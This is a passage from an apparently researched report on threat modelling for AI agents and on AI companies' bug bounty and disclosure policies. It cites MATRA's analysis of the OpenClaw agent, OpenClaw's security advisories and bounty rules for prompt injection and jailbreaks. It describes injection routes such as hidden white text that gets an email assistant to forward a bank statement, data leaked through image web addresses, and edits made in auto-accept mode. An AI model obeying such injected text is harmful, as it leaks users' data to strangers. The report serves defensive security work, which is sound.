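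None of the three methods identified excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe. For an agent, this is probably the worst gap. A team using these methods on the email assistant might record that a stranger can manipulate the model but never ask whether the model needs the tool for sending email. The methods also missed supply-chain flaws, unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of its hidden instructions, and misinformation.

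The study covers one system and a general list of risks, and nobody tried to attack the system, so it can't show which of the missing risks would have caused trouble. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods from a report, without using them. Even so, one said of data leaks through cloud services that "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own", so even an incomplete analysis can evidently teach a team something.

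### Threat models written by language models

The students needed about half an hour to find each correct threat, not counting the time to write it up. A language model can produce hundreds of threats in that time, so the question is how good those threats are. Researchers have measured this in very different ways.

*AegisShield* (Grofsky, 2025) compared more than 8,000 threats written by an AI tool with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The tool's threats were easier to read and close in meaning to the experts'. The paper measured closeness in meaning by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for completely dissimilar texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning. This is a weak test of a threat model, because "a stranger can make the assistant send mail" and "a stranger cannot make the assistant send mail" would probably count as similar, while a real threat that no expert had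 listed would get a low score.

Models have also struggled to sort threats, which is a narrower task than finding them. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories, and the best accuracy was 72%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so current models may do better. *ThreatForest* cites an evaluation on cloud infrastructure in which performance varied substantially with the prompting strategy, so two teams using the same model could produce quite different threat models.

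Eight experts evaluated *Auspex* (2025), an AI assistant for threat modelling. Each examined a machine-written threat model and judged whether each threat in it was realistic or a false positive. They mostly agreed that the threats were realistic and that the tool helped when people used it alongside their own expertise. This is evidence about precision rather than completeness, because noticing a missing threat is much harder than judging a listed one. The STRIDE students were weakest at noticing missing threats.

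Threat models are better tested on systems whose flaws are already known. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 realistic deployments on Amazon's cloud service, each with its design, set-up code and a record of its vulnerabilities. Researchers can therefore check whether a model's threat list includes real flaws. A similar collection of agents with known flaws would let researchers measure what share of those flaws a threat model identifies, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

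### MATRA's estimates for an OpenClaw agent

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much a control would help, which a threat list does not show. They applied a four-step method to OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Yue's email.

1. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram and lists the assets.
2. The system's owner rates how bad it would be if each asset leaked, changed without permission or became unavailable. The ratings are low, moderate or high. The analyst drops any attacker who lacks a motive or a way in.
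3. For each serious outcome, the analyst builds an attack tree, using the diagram and public catalogues such as OWASP's and MITRE's.
4. The analyst rates the likelihood of every path in the tree. For an attacker, this means comparing the attacker's skill with the skill the path requires, then judging how likely the path is to succeed against the existing controls. For an accident, it means judging how often the mistake would happen by itself.

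The likelihood of the outcome then follows from a simple rule:

*L*(outcome) = min over objectives [ max over paths *L*(path) ]

An attacker will choose the easiest path to each objective, so each objective takes the rating of its most likely path. The outcome requires every objective to succeed, so it takes the rating of the least likely objective. A table combines the outcome's rating with the impact to give a risk score between 1 and 9.

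Some evidence supports starting with the harm. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry, one that considers risk first and one that leaves it until last. People who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The two groups did not differ in how quickly they found high-priority threats, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time the risk-first group spent.

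Van hamme and colleagues applied MATRA to an imaginary developer who runs an online booking platform alone. The developer gives OpenClaw instructions through the messaging service Telegram, lets it answer customers' emails and allows it to run commands on the live database. The researchers identified nine harmful outcomes, eight of them with high impact, and worked through three in detail.

| Outcome | Cause | Default score | Score with controls |
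|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | A customer's email with hidden instructions | 9 | 9 with a sandbox; 3 with a recipient list and filtered replies as well |
| The booking platform goes down | A competitor's web page that makes the agent run an enormous database query | 9 | 3 with limits on queries |
| Booking records become corrupt | The agent's own mistake | 6 | 3 with read-only database access |

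The most useful finding is that a sandbox does not change the score of the customer data leak. The sandbox cuts off the agent's command line from the network, but the agent's email tool runs outside it. Telegram also loads images automatically, so the agent can leak a record by placing it in an image's web address. A developer who only followed the common advice to use a sandbox might have thought it prevented the leak.

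The scores are expert judgements, and nobody attacked the agent to check them. A fall from 9 to 3 does not mean that two thirds of thefts would stop. A high-impact outcome cannot score below 3, so a control that makes a leak rare gets the same score as one that makes it impossible.

A small change in judgement can also change the conclusion. In the third example, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent omits the "unpaid" condition and cancels paid ones too. The analysts rated such a mistake moderately likely. If they had rated it unlikely, the risk would have been 3 both with and without read-only access, and the control would have appeared worthless. Read-only access would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer asked. As an alternative that keeps the feature, Van hamme and colleagues mention having a person confirm each change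 before the database saves it.

The final score of 3 for the data leak looks too low. According to the researchers, OpenClaw's browser also runs outside the sandbox and can send data out. A recipient list does not close that route, as with the email assistant's web-page tool, and neither do filtered replies. If the route stays open, the score should probably still be 9. MATRA makes such a disagreement easy to locate, because every score traces back to particular ratings in a tree. But its rule picks the likeliest path from the analyst's list, so a missing path can make the score wrong, and the STRIDE students' lists were mostly incomplete.

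### OpenClaw's recorded flaws

OpenClaw quickly became popular, and other researchers have tested it and catalogued its flaws. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) covers 205 attack test cases, run with both GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.5 as the underlying model. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent blocked credential and data theft relatively well. With Kimi-K2.5, attacks succeeded more often in more categories. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that test results like these could replace some of the guesswork in MATRA's ratings.

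Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 advisories (notices of security flaws) filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. More than half concerned either the gateway, which connects all the other parts of the system (121), or the channels that receive messages (119). Many of the channel flaws arose because OpenClaw decided whom to trust by details that senders could change. Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads.

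This matters for MATRA because all its attack trees include the step of manipulating the model, which someone who takes over the gateway may not need to do. Van hamme and colleagues designed their method for threats specific to language models, so a team that uses it still needs an ordinary security review. The advisories have the opposite bias and probably undercount prompt injection, because maintainers can't patch it the way they can patch a faulty login check.

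The advisories also allow a rough comparison between a threat model and later discoveries. Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into ten areas open to attack. Three of these had no advisories by February, and had six between them by April. The researchers take this as confirmation that their list had the right scope, but the evidence is weak because the six were among 280 new advisories, and a list that aims to cover every interface will have a place for almost any flaw. Predicting where most flaws would appear was harder. In February the largest group, 46 of 190, concerned the filter that decides which commands the agent may run. By April that filter had dropped to third place, so a team that had set its priorities by the February count would have put the wrong part first.

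### Acting on threat models in New York

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied what happened after an organisation acted on its threat models. *The Battle for New York* (2018) describes how they introduced threat modelling to New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The staff had not used threat modelling before. Twenty-five people, 37% of the workforce, completed the study in 2017. Each attended a one-hour class and then spent up to an hour applying Center of Gravity, a military planning method, to their own job. In this method, people identify the asset on which their objective depends, work out what could disable it and plan its defence.

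Participants took about 37 minutes on average to produce a plan. Together they proposed 147 defensive measures. They judged that a third of these were new and that 31% would improve on existing ones, while the rest were already in place. Two senior managers thought 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats listed in them, though only 16 had enough detail to implement immediately. After 30 days, 20 participants said they used the ideas in their daily work and 21 had carried out at least one of their own measures.

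The researchers checked the records again after 120 days. On the participants' advice, the organisation had installed monitoring software on 1,331 computers it previously couldn't monitor. The software detected 541 intrusion attempts, which staff responded to. The organisation had also added a second login step to 80 accounts. Attackers abroad tried to take over seven privileged accounts, and the second step blocked them from five. One participant had recommended a bug bounty because automated scanners miss complicated flaws. In a 24-hour trial, 17 outside researchers found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, which the organisation then fixed.

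The 541 intrusion attempts are the largest figure, but the five accounts are better evidence. Monitoring software finds intrusion attempts wherever someone installs it. The organisation's lead engineer for the software believed that all 541 could have led to successful attacks or lost availability, but nobody knows how many would have. The five accounts are about as close as a field study can get to observing a prevented harm, because an attacker who reaches the second login step has presumably got past the password and would probably have got in without that step.

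It is less clear that threat modelling caused these improvements. A second login step was already standard advice, and an ordinary audit might have led to the same decision. Stevens and colleagues reply that the organisation followed the usual compliance standards and still hadn't taken these measures. That is a fair point, but the study had no comparison group. The participants were volunteers, and two hours of attention from outside researchers might have prompted improvements whatever method they taught. The effect of threat modelling is also hard to isolate in the bug bounty trial, where the threat model showed that a search was needed and outside researchers found the flaws.

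None of these researchers measured how much harm threat modelling prevented in a deployed AI agent. The New York study would be a reasonable model for doing so, with two changes. A company that runs many agents could introduce threat modelling to its teams in a random order, so that teams still waiting would serve as a comparison. It would also have to log attacks and mistakes in the same way from before the first team started. In New York, the monitoring software was one of the improvements, so there was no earlier count of intrusion attempts on those computers to compare with the 541.

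## What AI companies' bug bounties accept and pay

In New York's 24-hour trial, outside researchers attacked a public web server, which usually gives the same response to the same request. An AI agent may obey a hostile email on one run and ignore it on the next, so a company that receives a bug report can't always tell whether the flaw is real. It also has to decide whether a reworded attack counts as a new flaw. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have answered these questions differently, and their rules determine which flaws hunters have reason to look for.

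### From submission to publication

Suppose a hunter finds that white text on a white background in an email makes the email assistant forward the user's latest bank statement to a stranger. The hunter has to demonstrate this without touching anyone's real mail. OpenAI requires the "victims" to be test accounts that the researcher owns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Anthropic tells hunters to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. The hunter writes up the exact email, the steps and the result. Anthropic and OpenAI take reports through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, companies that host bounty programmes for others, while Microsoft has its own portal. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also asks for the conversation ID, which the hunter gets by typing a short command into the chat.

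Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. Triage follows, and HackerOne advises every programme to publish a target time for deciding whether a report describes a real flaw. To decide, staff try to reproduce the attack. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why this often fails. Closely related models respond differently to the same text, and further training can make a flaw disappear and come back. Even with a clear video of the attack, staff may be unable to reproduce it. They then can't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works "about once every hundred times".

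The companies put most of this burden on the bug hunter. Anthropic pays nothing for a report it can't reproduce, and may close theoretical reports that come from scanners or AI tools. In its Copilot programme, Microsoft pays a tenth of the full reward for an incomplete report.

The company next checks for duplicates, because Google and Anthropic pay only the first person to report a flaw. In ordinary software, two reports are duplicates if they lead to the same faulty line of code. With the email assistant, a second hunter may send a differently worded white paragraph with the same effect. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If that cause is the model's tendency to follow instructions in emails, every later wording is a duplicate, even if the company's fix stopped only the first. A hunter who suspects that a new wording will be rejected as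 a duplicate has little reason to test whether the fix works.

Companies may also decline to pay for kinds of flaw they already know about. Microsoft says it typically pays nothing for types of vulnerability for which it is investigating broad fixes. Anthropic is redesigning the prompt that Claude Code, its coding agent, shows to ask the user's permission before running a command. It warns that it will probably close reports of ways around the prompt as duplicates if the new design will fix them. This saves the company from paying repeatedly for one problem, but it weakens researchers' incentive to look for such flaws while users are still exposed.

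The reward usually depends on severity. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the user must click at least once, the rating drops to important. The white paragraph might therefore be critical in an assistant that summarises new mail automatically and important in one that waits for the user to ask. In the Copilot programme, the lower rating would halve the reward. If a hunter disputes a rating, HackerOne suggests that the company explain its reasoning and ask for more detail about how far the attack could go.

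Anthropic promises to fix confirmed flaws "to the extent feasible". The fix may be only a warning in the documentation, in which case Anthropic may pay $100 for the report. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year. About one in six led a product team to change something, a rate similar to that of Google's bounties overall.

Publication is the last step, and not every report reaches it. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before disclosing anything. OpenAI reserves a CVE number for a qualifying flaw, lists it publicly after disclosure and credits the reporter on request. Google summarises its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Under the rules in *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports to its main programme that arrive from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least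 30 days after the fix and seven days after telling the researcher about the reward, and researchers can remain anonymous. If Google applies the same rule to its AI programme, outsiders will be able to read its most serious agent reports from 2027, but not those that earned less than $10,000 or were rejected.

### OpenAI's safety and security programmes

OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in 2023, excluded problems with the model's behaviour. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026, OpenAI partly reversed this exclusion with its Safety Bug Bounty, which covers flaws that could cause real harm even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability.

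For agents, the main entry in the new programme is text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The programme also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful actions if the hunter can show plausible and material harm. Hunters may test connections to outside tools through MCP, but must follow the terms of whoever runs the tool, so they may be unable to test somebody else's server that they suspect is unsafe.

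OpenAI's bounty for abuse and safety risks pays up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI does not reward "requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro. A hunter who reports the white paragraph would therefore do better to recommend a list of approved recipients than to suggest making the model harder to trick, which might count as a general improvement.

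OpenAI pays much more in its older security bounty, which covers conventional vulnerabilities. In November 2026 it raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the developer platform now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one earns up to $100,000, the same maximum as before.

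The $172,000 in the headlines comes from multiplying that ceiling by three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives two of them, 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The third depends on the researcher's loyalty tier, and the published total implies that the top tier is also worth 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

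The same multipliers apply to another of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Its reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is $30,000 multiplied by all three bonuses. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that these sums are illustrations and that OpenAI had not paid out the $171,925. Few hunters will qualify for every bonus. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days where the new ranges were higher.

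The increase was for the security programme, so the $7,500 limit for hijacked agents presumably still applies. The difference is odd from the victim's point of view, because a stranger who reads private mail does the same damage whether they exploited a coding error or tricked the agent with persuasive text. OpenAI may pay less for hijackings because engineers can fix a coding error permanently, whereas a new wording may be enough to hijack the agent again. OpenAI's staff can also move reports between the programmes, so when a hijacking gives the attacker access to an account, its classification could matter more to the hunter than its severity.

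### Google and Microsoft pay for consequences

Google started a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are out of scope. However, the programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, or that send out sensitive information without the user's approval, and prompt injection is an obvious way to do either. These rules would be consistent if Google pays for the harm an injection causes rather than the injection itself. In that case, a report that hidden white text can change the assistant's tone would earn nothing, while a report that the same text can make it forward a bank statement could earn thousands of dollars.

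Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* names the categories in Google's programme. "Rogue actions", which change the victim's account or data, earn the most, up to $20,000 in flagship products such as the Gemini apps and the AI features in Search. They earn up to $15,000 in a middle tier that includes the coding agent Jules. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in both tiers and $10,000 in other products. Phishing and theft of the model itself earn up to $5,000. Bonuses for report quality can raise the top reward to $30,000, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* also reports.

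Google changed other bounties in 2026, but apparently not these prices. *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a revision to the Android and Chrome bounties, which now favour flaws that automated tools struggle to find. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in October Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme after a surge of automated submissions.

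Microsoft's Copilot programme pays between $100 and $30,000. It classifies prompt injection as "inference manipulation", which earns $8,000 if critical, $4,000 if important and $1,000 if moderate. A hunter might earn more by reporting a prompt injection as "information disclosure", which earns $12,000 if critical, because Microsoft pays the highest single award for which a report qualifies. Flaws that let an attacker run code earn up to $30,000. Microsoft excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to extract the model's hidden instructions, and cases where the model only appears to have run a hunter's code.

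This programme covers the consumer version of Copilot, which people use with a personal account. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word and Teams, is closer to the email assistant. Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. A flaw found today would probably fall under Microsoft's broader "In Scope by Default" policy, which made all its online services eligible for rewards (Microsoft, 2025). The event's rules excluded flaws in agents that customers build themselves with an insecure design, so a company that makes its own email assistant with Microsoft's tools can't expect Microsoft's bounty to find the mistakes in it.

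Bounties that pay for consequences leave out the false summary that led the user to pay a supplier's invoice to a thief, because the agent itself leaked nothing and changed nothing in the user's account. Microsoft reserves its critical and important ratings for prompt injections that steal data or take privileged actions. It lists false or misleading output under "content-related issues", which it doesn't rate for severity. Google would probably also treat the summary as a content problem, which it wants users to report through buttons in the product. OpenAI's phrase "harmful action" might cover the summary, but only if a triager counts writing it as an action.

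### What Anthropic leaves to the user

Anthropic's public programme covers its infrastructure and code, under a policy dated May 2026. Model content, including jailbreaks, harmful answers and invented facts, is out of scope, though researchers can email these to a separate address. Whether a hijacked agent is in scope depends on what the hostile text makes it do. If the text gets Claude Code to run a command without the user's permission, researchers can report the failure of the permission prompt, which is part of the code. Text that only persuades the model to write something false is out of scope, because the result is model content.

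Anthropic also excludes cases where other programs run files that Claude Code changed in "auto-accept edits" mode. In this mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder without asking each time. For example, a stranger's text in a downloaded project could get Claude Code to alter a script that the developer's computer runs every night, and the stranger's commands would then run on that computer. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. That is defensible, since the mode exists to remove the questions, but many users will not have considered what else runs those files, and bounty hunters will earn no reward for showing them. A team that uses Claude Code therefore has to include this route in its own threat model.

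The companies also treat new features differently. OpenAI's 1.30 bonus encourages hunters to test them, whereas Anthropic treats products in beta or research preview as "non-core" for the first month, which presumably means lower rewards. Anthropic avoids paying full price for flaws that its own staff might soon find. OpenAI's approach seems better for users of an agent that can already send mail, because attackers can exploit its flaws during that first month.

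The table compares the highest published rewards for the attacks discussed so far with those for universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for through private programmes.

| Finding | Programme | Highest published reward |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text makes an agent leak the user's data | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 |
| | Microsoft Copilot | $8,000, or $12,000 as information disclosure |
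| | Google AI, flagship products | $15,000 before bonuses |
| A stranger's text makes an agent change the user's data | Google AI, flagship products | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| A critical flaw in conventional code | Microsoft Copilot | $30,000 |
| | OpenAI security bounty | $30,000, or $100,000 if exceptional, before bonuses |
| A universal jailbreak on biological threats | Anthropic, private | $35,000 |
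| | OpenAI, private | $50,000 |

A bug hunter who can do all of these things would be paid least for attacks on agents. But the incentive also depends on how long an attack takes to find, and a hijacking may take an afternoon while a universal jailbreak may take weeks.

### The argument over jailbreaks

Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks when it launched its first AI bounty in 2023. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to say whom it harms. Two jailbreaks are hard to compare, so Google can't easily tell which hunter was first. There may also be an infinite number of them for any model, so fixing them all may be impossible. Google added that jailbreaks have real, negative effects and that researchers kept asking it to pay for them. In 2025 it kept the exclusion because it considered a vulnerability programme the wrong format for content problems.

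OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes but pay for them in private ones. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a researcher applies and, if accepted, signs a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic provides a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its latest model with the same filters as the public version. The researcher looks for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to many questions. Anthropic grades the answers for accuracy and detail and pays up to $35,000 for each new technique.

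OpenAI's version began as a series of campaigns for particular models. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering the moderation system. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme requires a non-disclosure agreement.

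These programmes avoid each of Google's objections by narrowing their scope. A jailbreak that affects only the user's own session still matters when the danger is that the user will build a biological weapon, because the victims are other people. A fixed set of questions gives the company a common test for every entry, and paying only for new or first successes reduces disputes over duplicates. The supply of jailbreaks may still be infinite, but the company only wants to know whether anyone can get through a particular set of filters, and one success shows that.

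Google's case is stronger against an open offer to pay for any jailbreak. Such an offer would attract many variations on prompts that make a model swear, which OpenAI explicitly excludes. Private programmes also have drawbacks: they depend on a few vetted people, cover only biology as a standing subject, and keep the results from other companies that might face the same attack. Google seemed to move towards this compromise in its post about the first year, when it planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and work out how to measure their impact and recognise duplicates.

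The "own session" objection is weakest for agents, because an attack in the user's own session can harm others. If a customer talks a shop's support agent into issuing a refund that breaks the shop's rules, the shop loses the money. A user might also get a coding agent to drop its safety rules and attack someone else's computer. Microsoft's exclusion is more useful because it covers only prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

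Companies pay for reports of indirect prompt injection, even though the objections about duplicates and endless variations apply to it almost as strongly as to jailbreaks. They can do so because a hijacked agent has to do something observable, such as send a message, and the company can block that route however the injection is worded. A jailbreak that only produces text gives the company no such route to block. This is a better reason for treating the two differently than any of the three Google gives.

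### An attack that works one time in ten

Suppose the white paragraph makes the assistant forward the bank statement in one run out of ten. Under OpenAI's 50% rule it earns nothing. But as the attack tree showed, an attacker who sends 20 such emails succeeds at least once 88% of the time if the attempts are independent. Seven are enough to pass the halfway mark:

1 − 0.9^7 = 52%

So a hunter could describe the flaw as a seven-email attack and argue that it meets OpenAI's threshold of behaviour that is reproducible at least 50% of the time. It is unclear from the rule whether that would count. A triager could reasonably object that seven near-identical emails might alert the user, or that the assistant might read them all together and respond to none. The hunter could answer by running the seven-email attack many times, each time from a fresh inbox, and reporting how often it worked.

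The best defence of the rule is the cost of checking. If an attack works with probability *p* on each run, the number of runs *n* that gives staff a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is the smallest *n* for which

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≥ 0.95

To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once, staff need 5 runs if it works half the time, 29 if it works one time in ten, and 299 if it works, in Google's words, "once every hundred times". False reports take more work, because staff have to complete all the runs before they can dismiss one with the same confidence. A company that receives hundreds of doubtful reports a week can't do that by hand. It could use a script that resets the assistant, sends the email and records the result, and it could require the hunter to supply the script.

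A 50% threshold is also hard to apply precisely. Suppose OpenAI tests each report ten times (a hypothetical number) and accepts it if at least five runs succeed. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would still fail this test 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time. The model may also have changed since the hunter measured the rate. More runs would make the result more reliable but use up some of the time that the threshold saves.

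Microsoft has used a looser standard. For reports submitted before 20 October 2026, its *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* defines a reliable proof as one that, among other things, reproduces the flaw "reliably within a reasonable period of time". A script that sends 30 emails in a few minutes and nearly always gets one bank statement back would arguably qualify. Microsoft wrote the standard for ordinary software and has since introduced new requirements for complete reports. Still, a time limit suits agents better than a required success rate per attempt, because it is closer to what an attacker cares about.

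A company could go further and accept any attack that is likely enough to succeed at least once in the number of attempts an attacker could easily make. If it chose 20 emails and kept the 50% requirement, an attack would qualify with a success rate of about 3.4% per email. The company would receive more valid reports and pay more in total, though it could offer less for attacks that succeed less often. Under the present rule, an attack that succeeds between 3% and 50% of the time may be dangerous and still earn nothing from OpenAI, so OpenAI's own testers have to look for it.

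Bug bounties are less likely to cover accidents than rare attacks. ITPro reports that OpenAI's safety programme accepts only flaws that an attacker can abuse and that are consistently reproducible, so an agent's accidental deletion of Summer Yue's email would not qualify. If a bug hunter found that a very long email reliably made the agent forget the user's instruction, OpenAI would probably pay for the report, because a stranger could use such an email to cause the same deletion on purpose.

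## A survey of AI vendors' disclosure policies

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft publish detailed rules on which AI flaws bug hunters may report. Most companies that sell AI products do not, so someone who finds a way to hijack a smaller company's agent may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the published policies of 264 AI vendors to measure how common this is.

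### Who has a policy

Piao and colleagues sampled vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories such as code assistants and model providers. They kept companies whose products depend substantially on AI and left out those that had only added a chatbot to a website. For each vendor, they looked for a reporting policy on its website, on three bounty platforms, in web search results and in security.txt, a standard file that lists a website's security contacts.

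Ninety-six vendors, or 36%, had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Another 40% ran bug bounty programmes, and about 16% ran unpaid vulnerability disclosure programmes. The remaining 21 vendors offered only an email address or similar contact. Companies that build models were much less likely than the rest to lack a channel. Only 8% had none, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

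The researchers then searched the 168 policies for text about AI and found some at 48 vendors, 18% of the sample. They split this text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic, such as an accepted type of flaw or a reason for excluding one. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher then labelled the rest.

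The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, because Gartner's lists favour established products. A preliminary look at smaller vendors suggested they had not yet addressed AI flaws. However, the policies date from August 2025 or earlier, so the survey misses Google's separate AI programme and OpenAI's safety bounty.

### Which flaws vendors accept

The table shows how many policies accept or exclude some of the flaw types that the survey counted.

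| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model without permission) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages cover only vendors that mention the flaw. The 71% for prompt injection is 10 of 14 policies, and those ten vendors are less than 4% of the sample. The counts are also so small that a minor error can noticeably change a percentage. Piao and colleagues give the hallucination rate as 14% in one place and 17% in another, and the higher figure looks like one acceptance divided by six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions.

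Vendors are most willing to accept a flaw when the policy defines it by the damage it does. They accepted 91% of the flaws described as violations of a security goal, such as unauthorised access. Google and Microsoft likewise pay bounties for the consequences of an injection. A bug hunter's choice of words can therefore matter. Someone who finds that hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward a bank statement could report it as "prompt injection", which four policies exclude, or as unauthorised access to data, which none of them exclude.

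Eight vendors excluded certain flaws because the reports showed too little impact. Seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, five objected that reports were not reproducible, and two, including OpenAI, argued that they could not fix such problems directly. Few vendors published reward amounts. Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid on the same scale as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

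Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
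- **Silent (115 vendors).** These have a reporting channel but no rules about AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Only seven of these refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 are the vendors with no channel at all.

The last label is misleading, because a young company that never set up a security contact has not decided to restrict anything. The boundaries between the groups are also approximate, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse total 53, while the survey counts only 48 vendors as mentioning AI.

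### Policies compared with incidents

Piao and colleagues checked whether the policies cover the harms that occur by linking vendors in their sample to 320 incidents, up to the end of 2024, in the AI Incident Database. This public collection of AI failures relies heavily on news reports. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such content problems. Several large vendors paid close attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), which accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

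The mismatch doesn't show that the vendors chose badly. Journalists notice a chatbot's offensive answer more easily than a stolen mailbox, and a company may fix a security flaw without telling anyone. If bounties work, the flaws they cover should also cause fewer incidents, so a low count could be a sign of success. The count is also weak evidence about severity, or about agents, since few people had given an AI system control of their email by 2024. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track content problems through dedicated reporting channels and share data with outside researchers, but they do not ask vendors to pay bounties for these problems.

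### What happens to a report

A study of written policies can't show what a company does with the reports it receives. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no written rules about AI flaws but had still fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model problems from its bug bounty but gives an email address for reporting them, which would count as a back channel in the survey's proactive group. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages AI safety research projects, wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) that he received only an automated reply.

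That is one person's account of one report. Piao and colleagues cite a somewhat broader test, in which researchers told several companies that hidden characters could disrupt their commercial language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the model providers did not fix the problem at the time.

A bounty programme's own statistics can be hard to interpret. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports by the time of writing, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but the post also suggests that too few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may be keeping payments down. OpenAI doesn't publish the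 number of rejected reports or the reasons for rejection, which would help to settle the question.

### Legal protection and non-disclosure agreements

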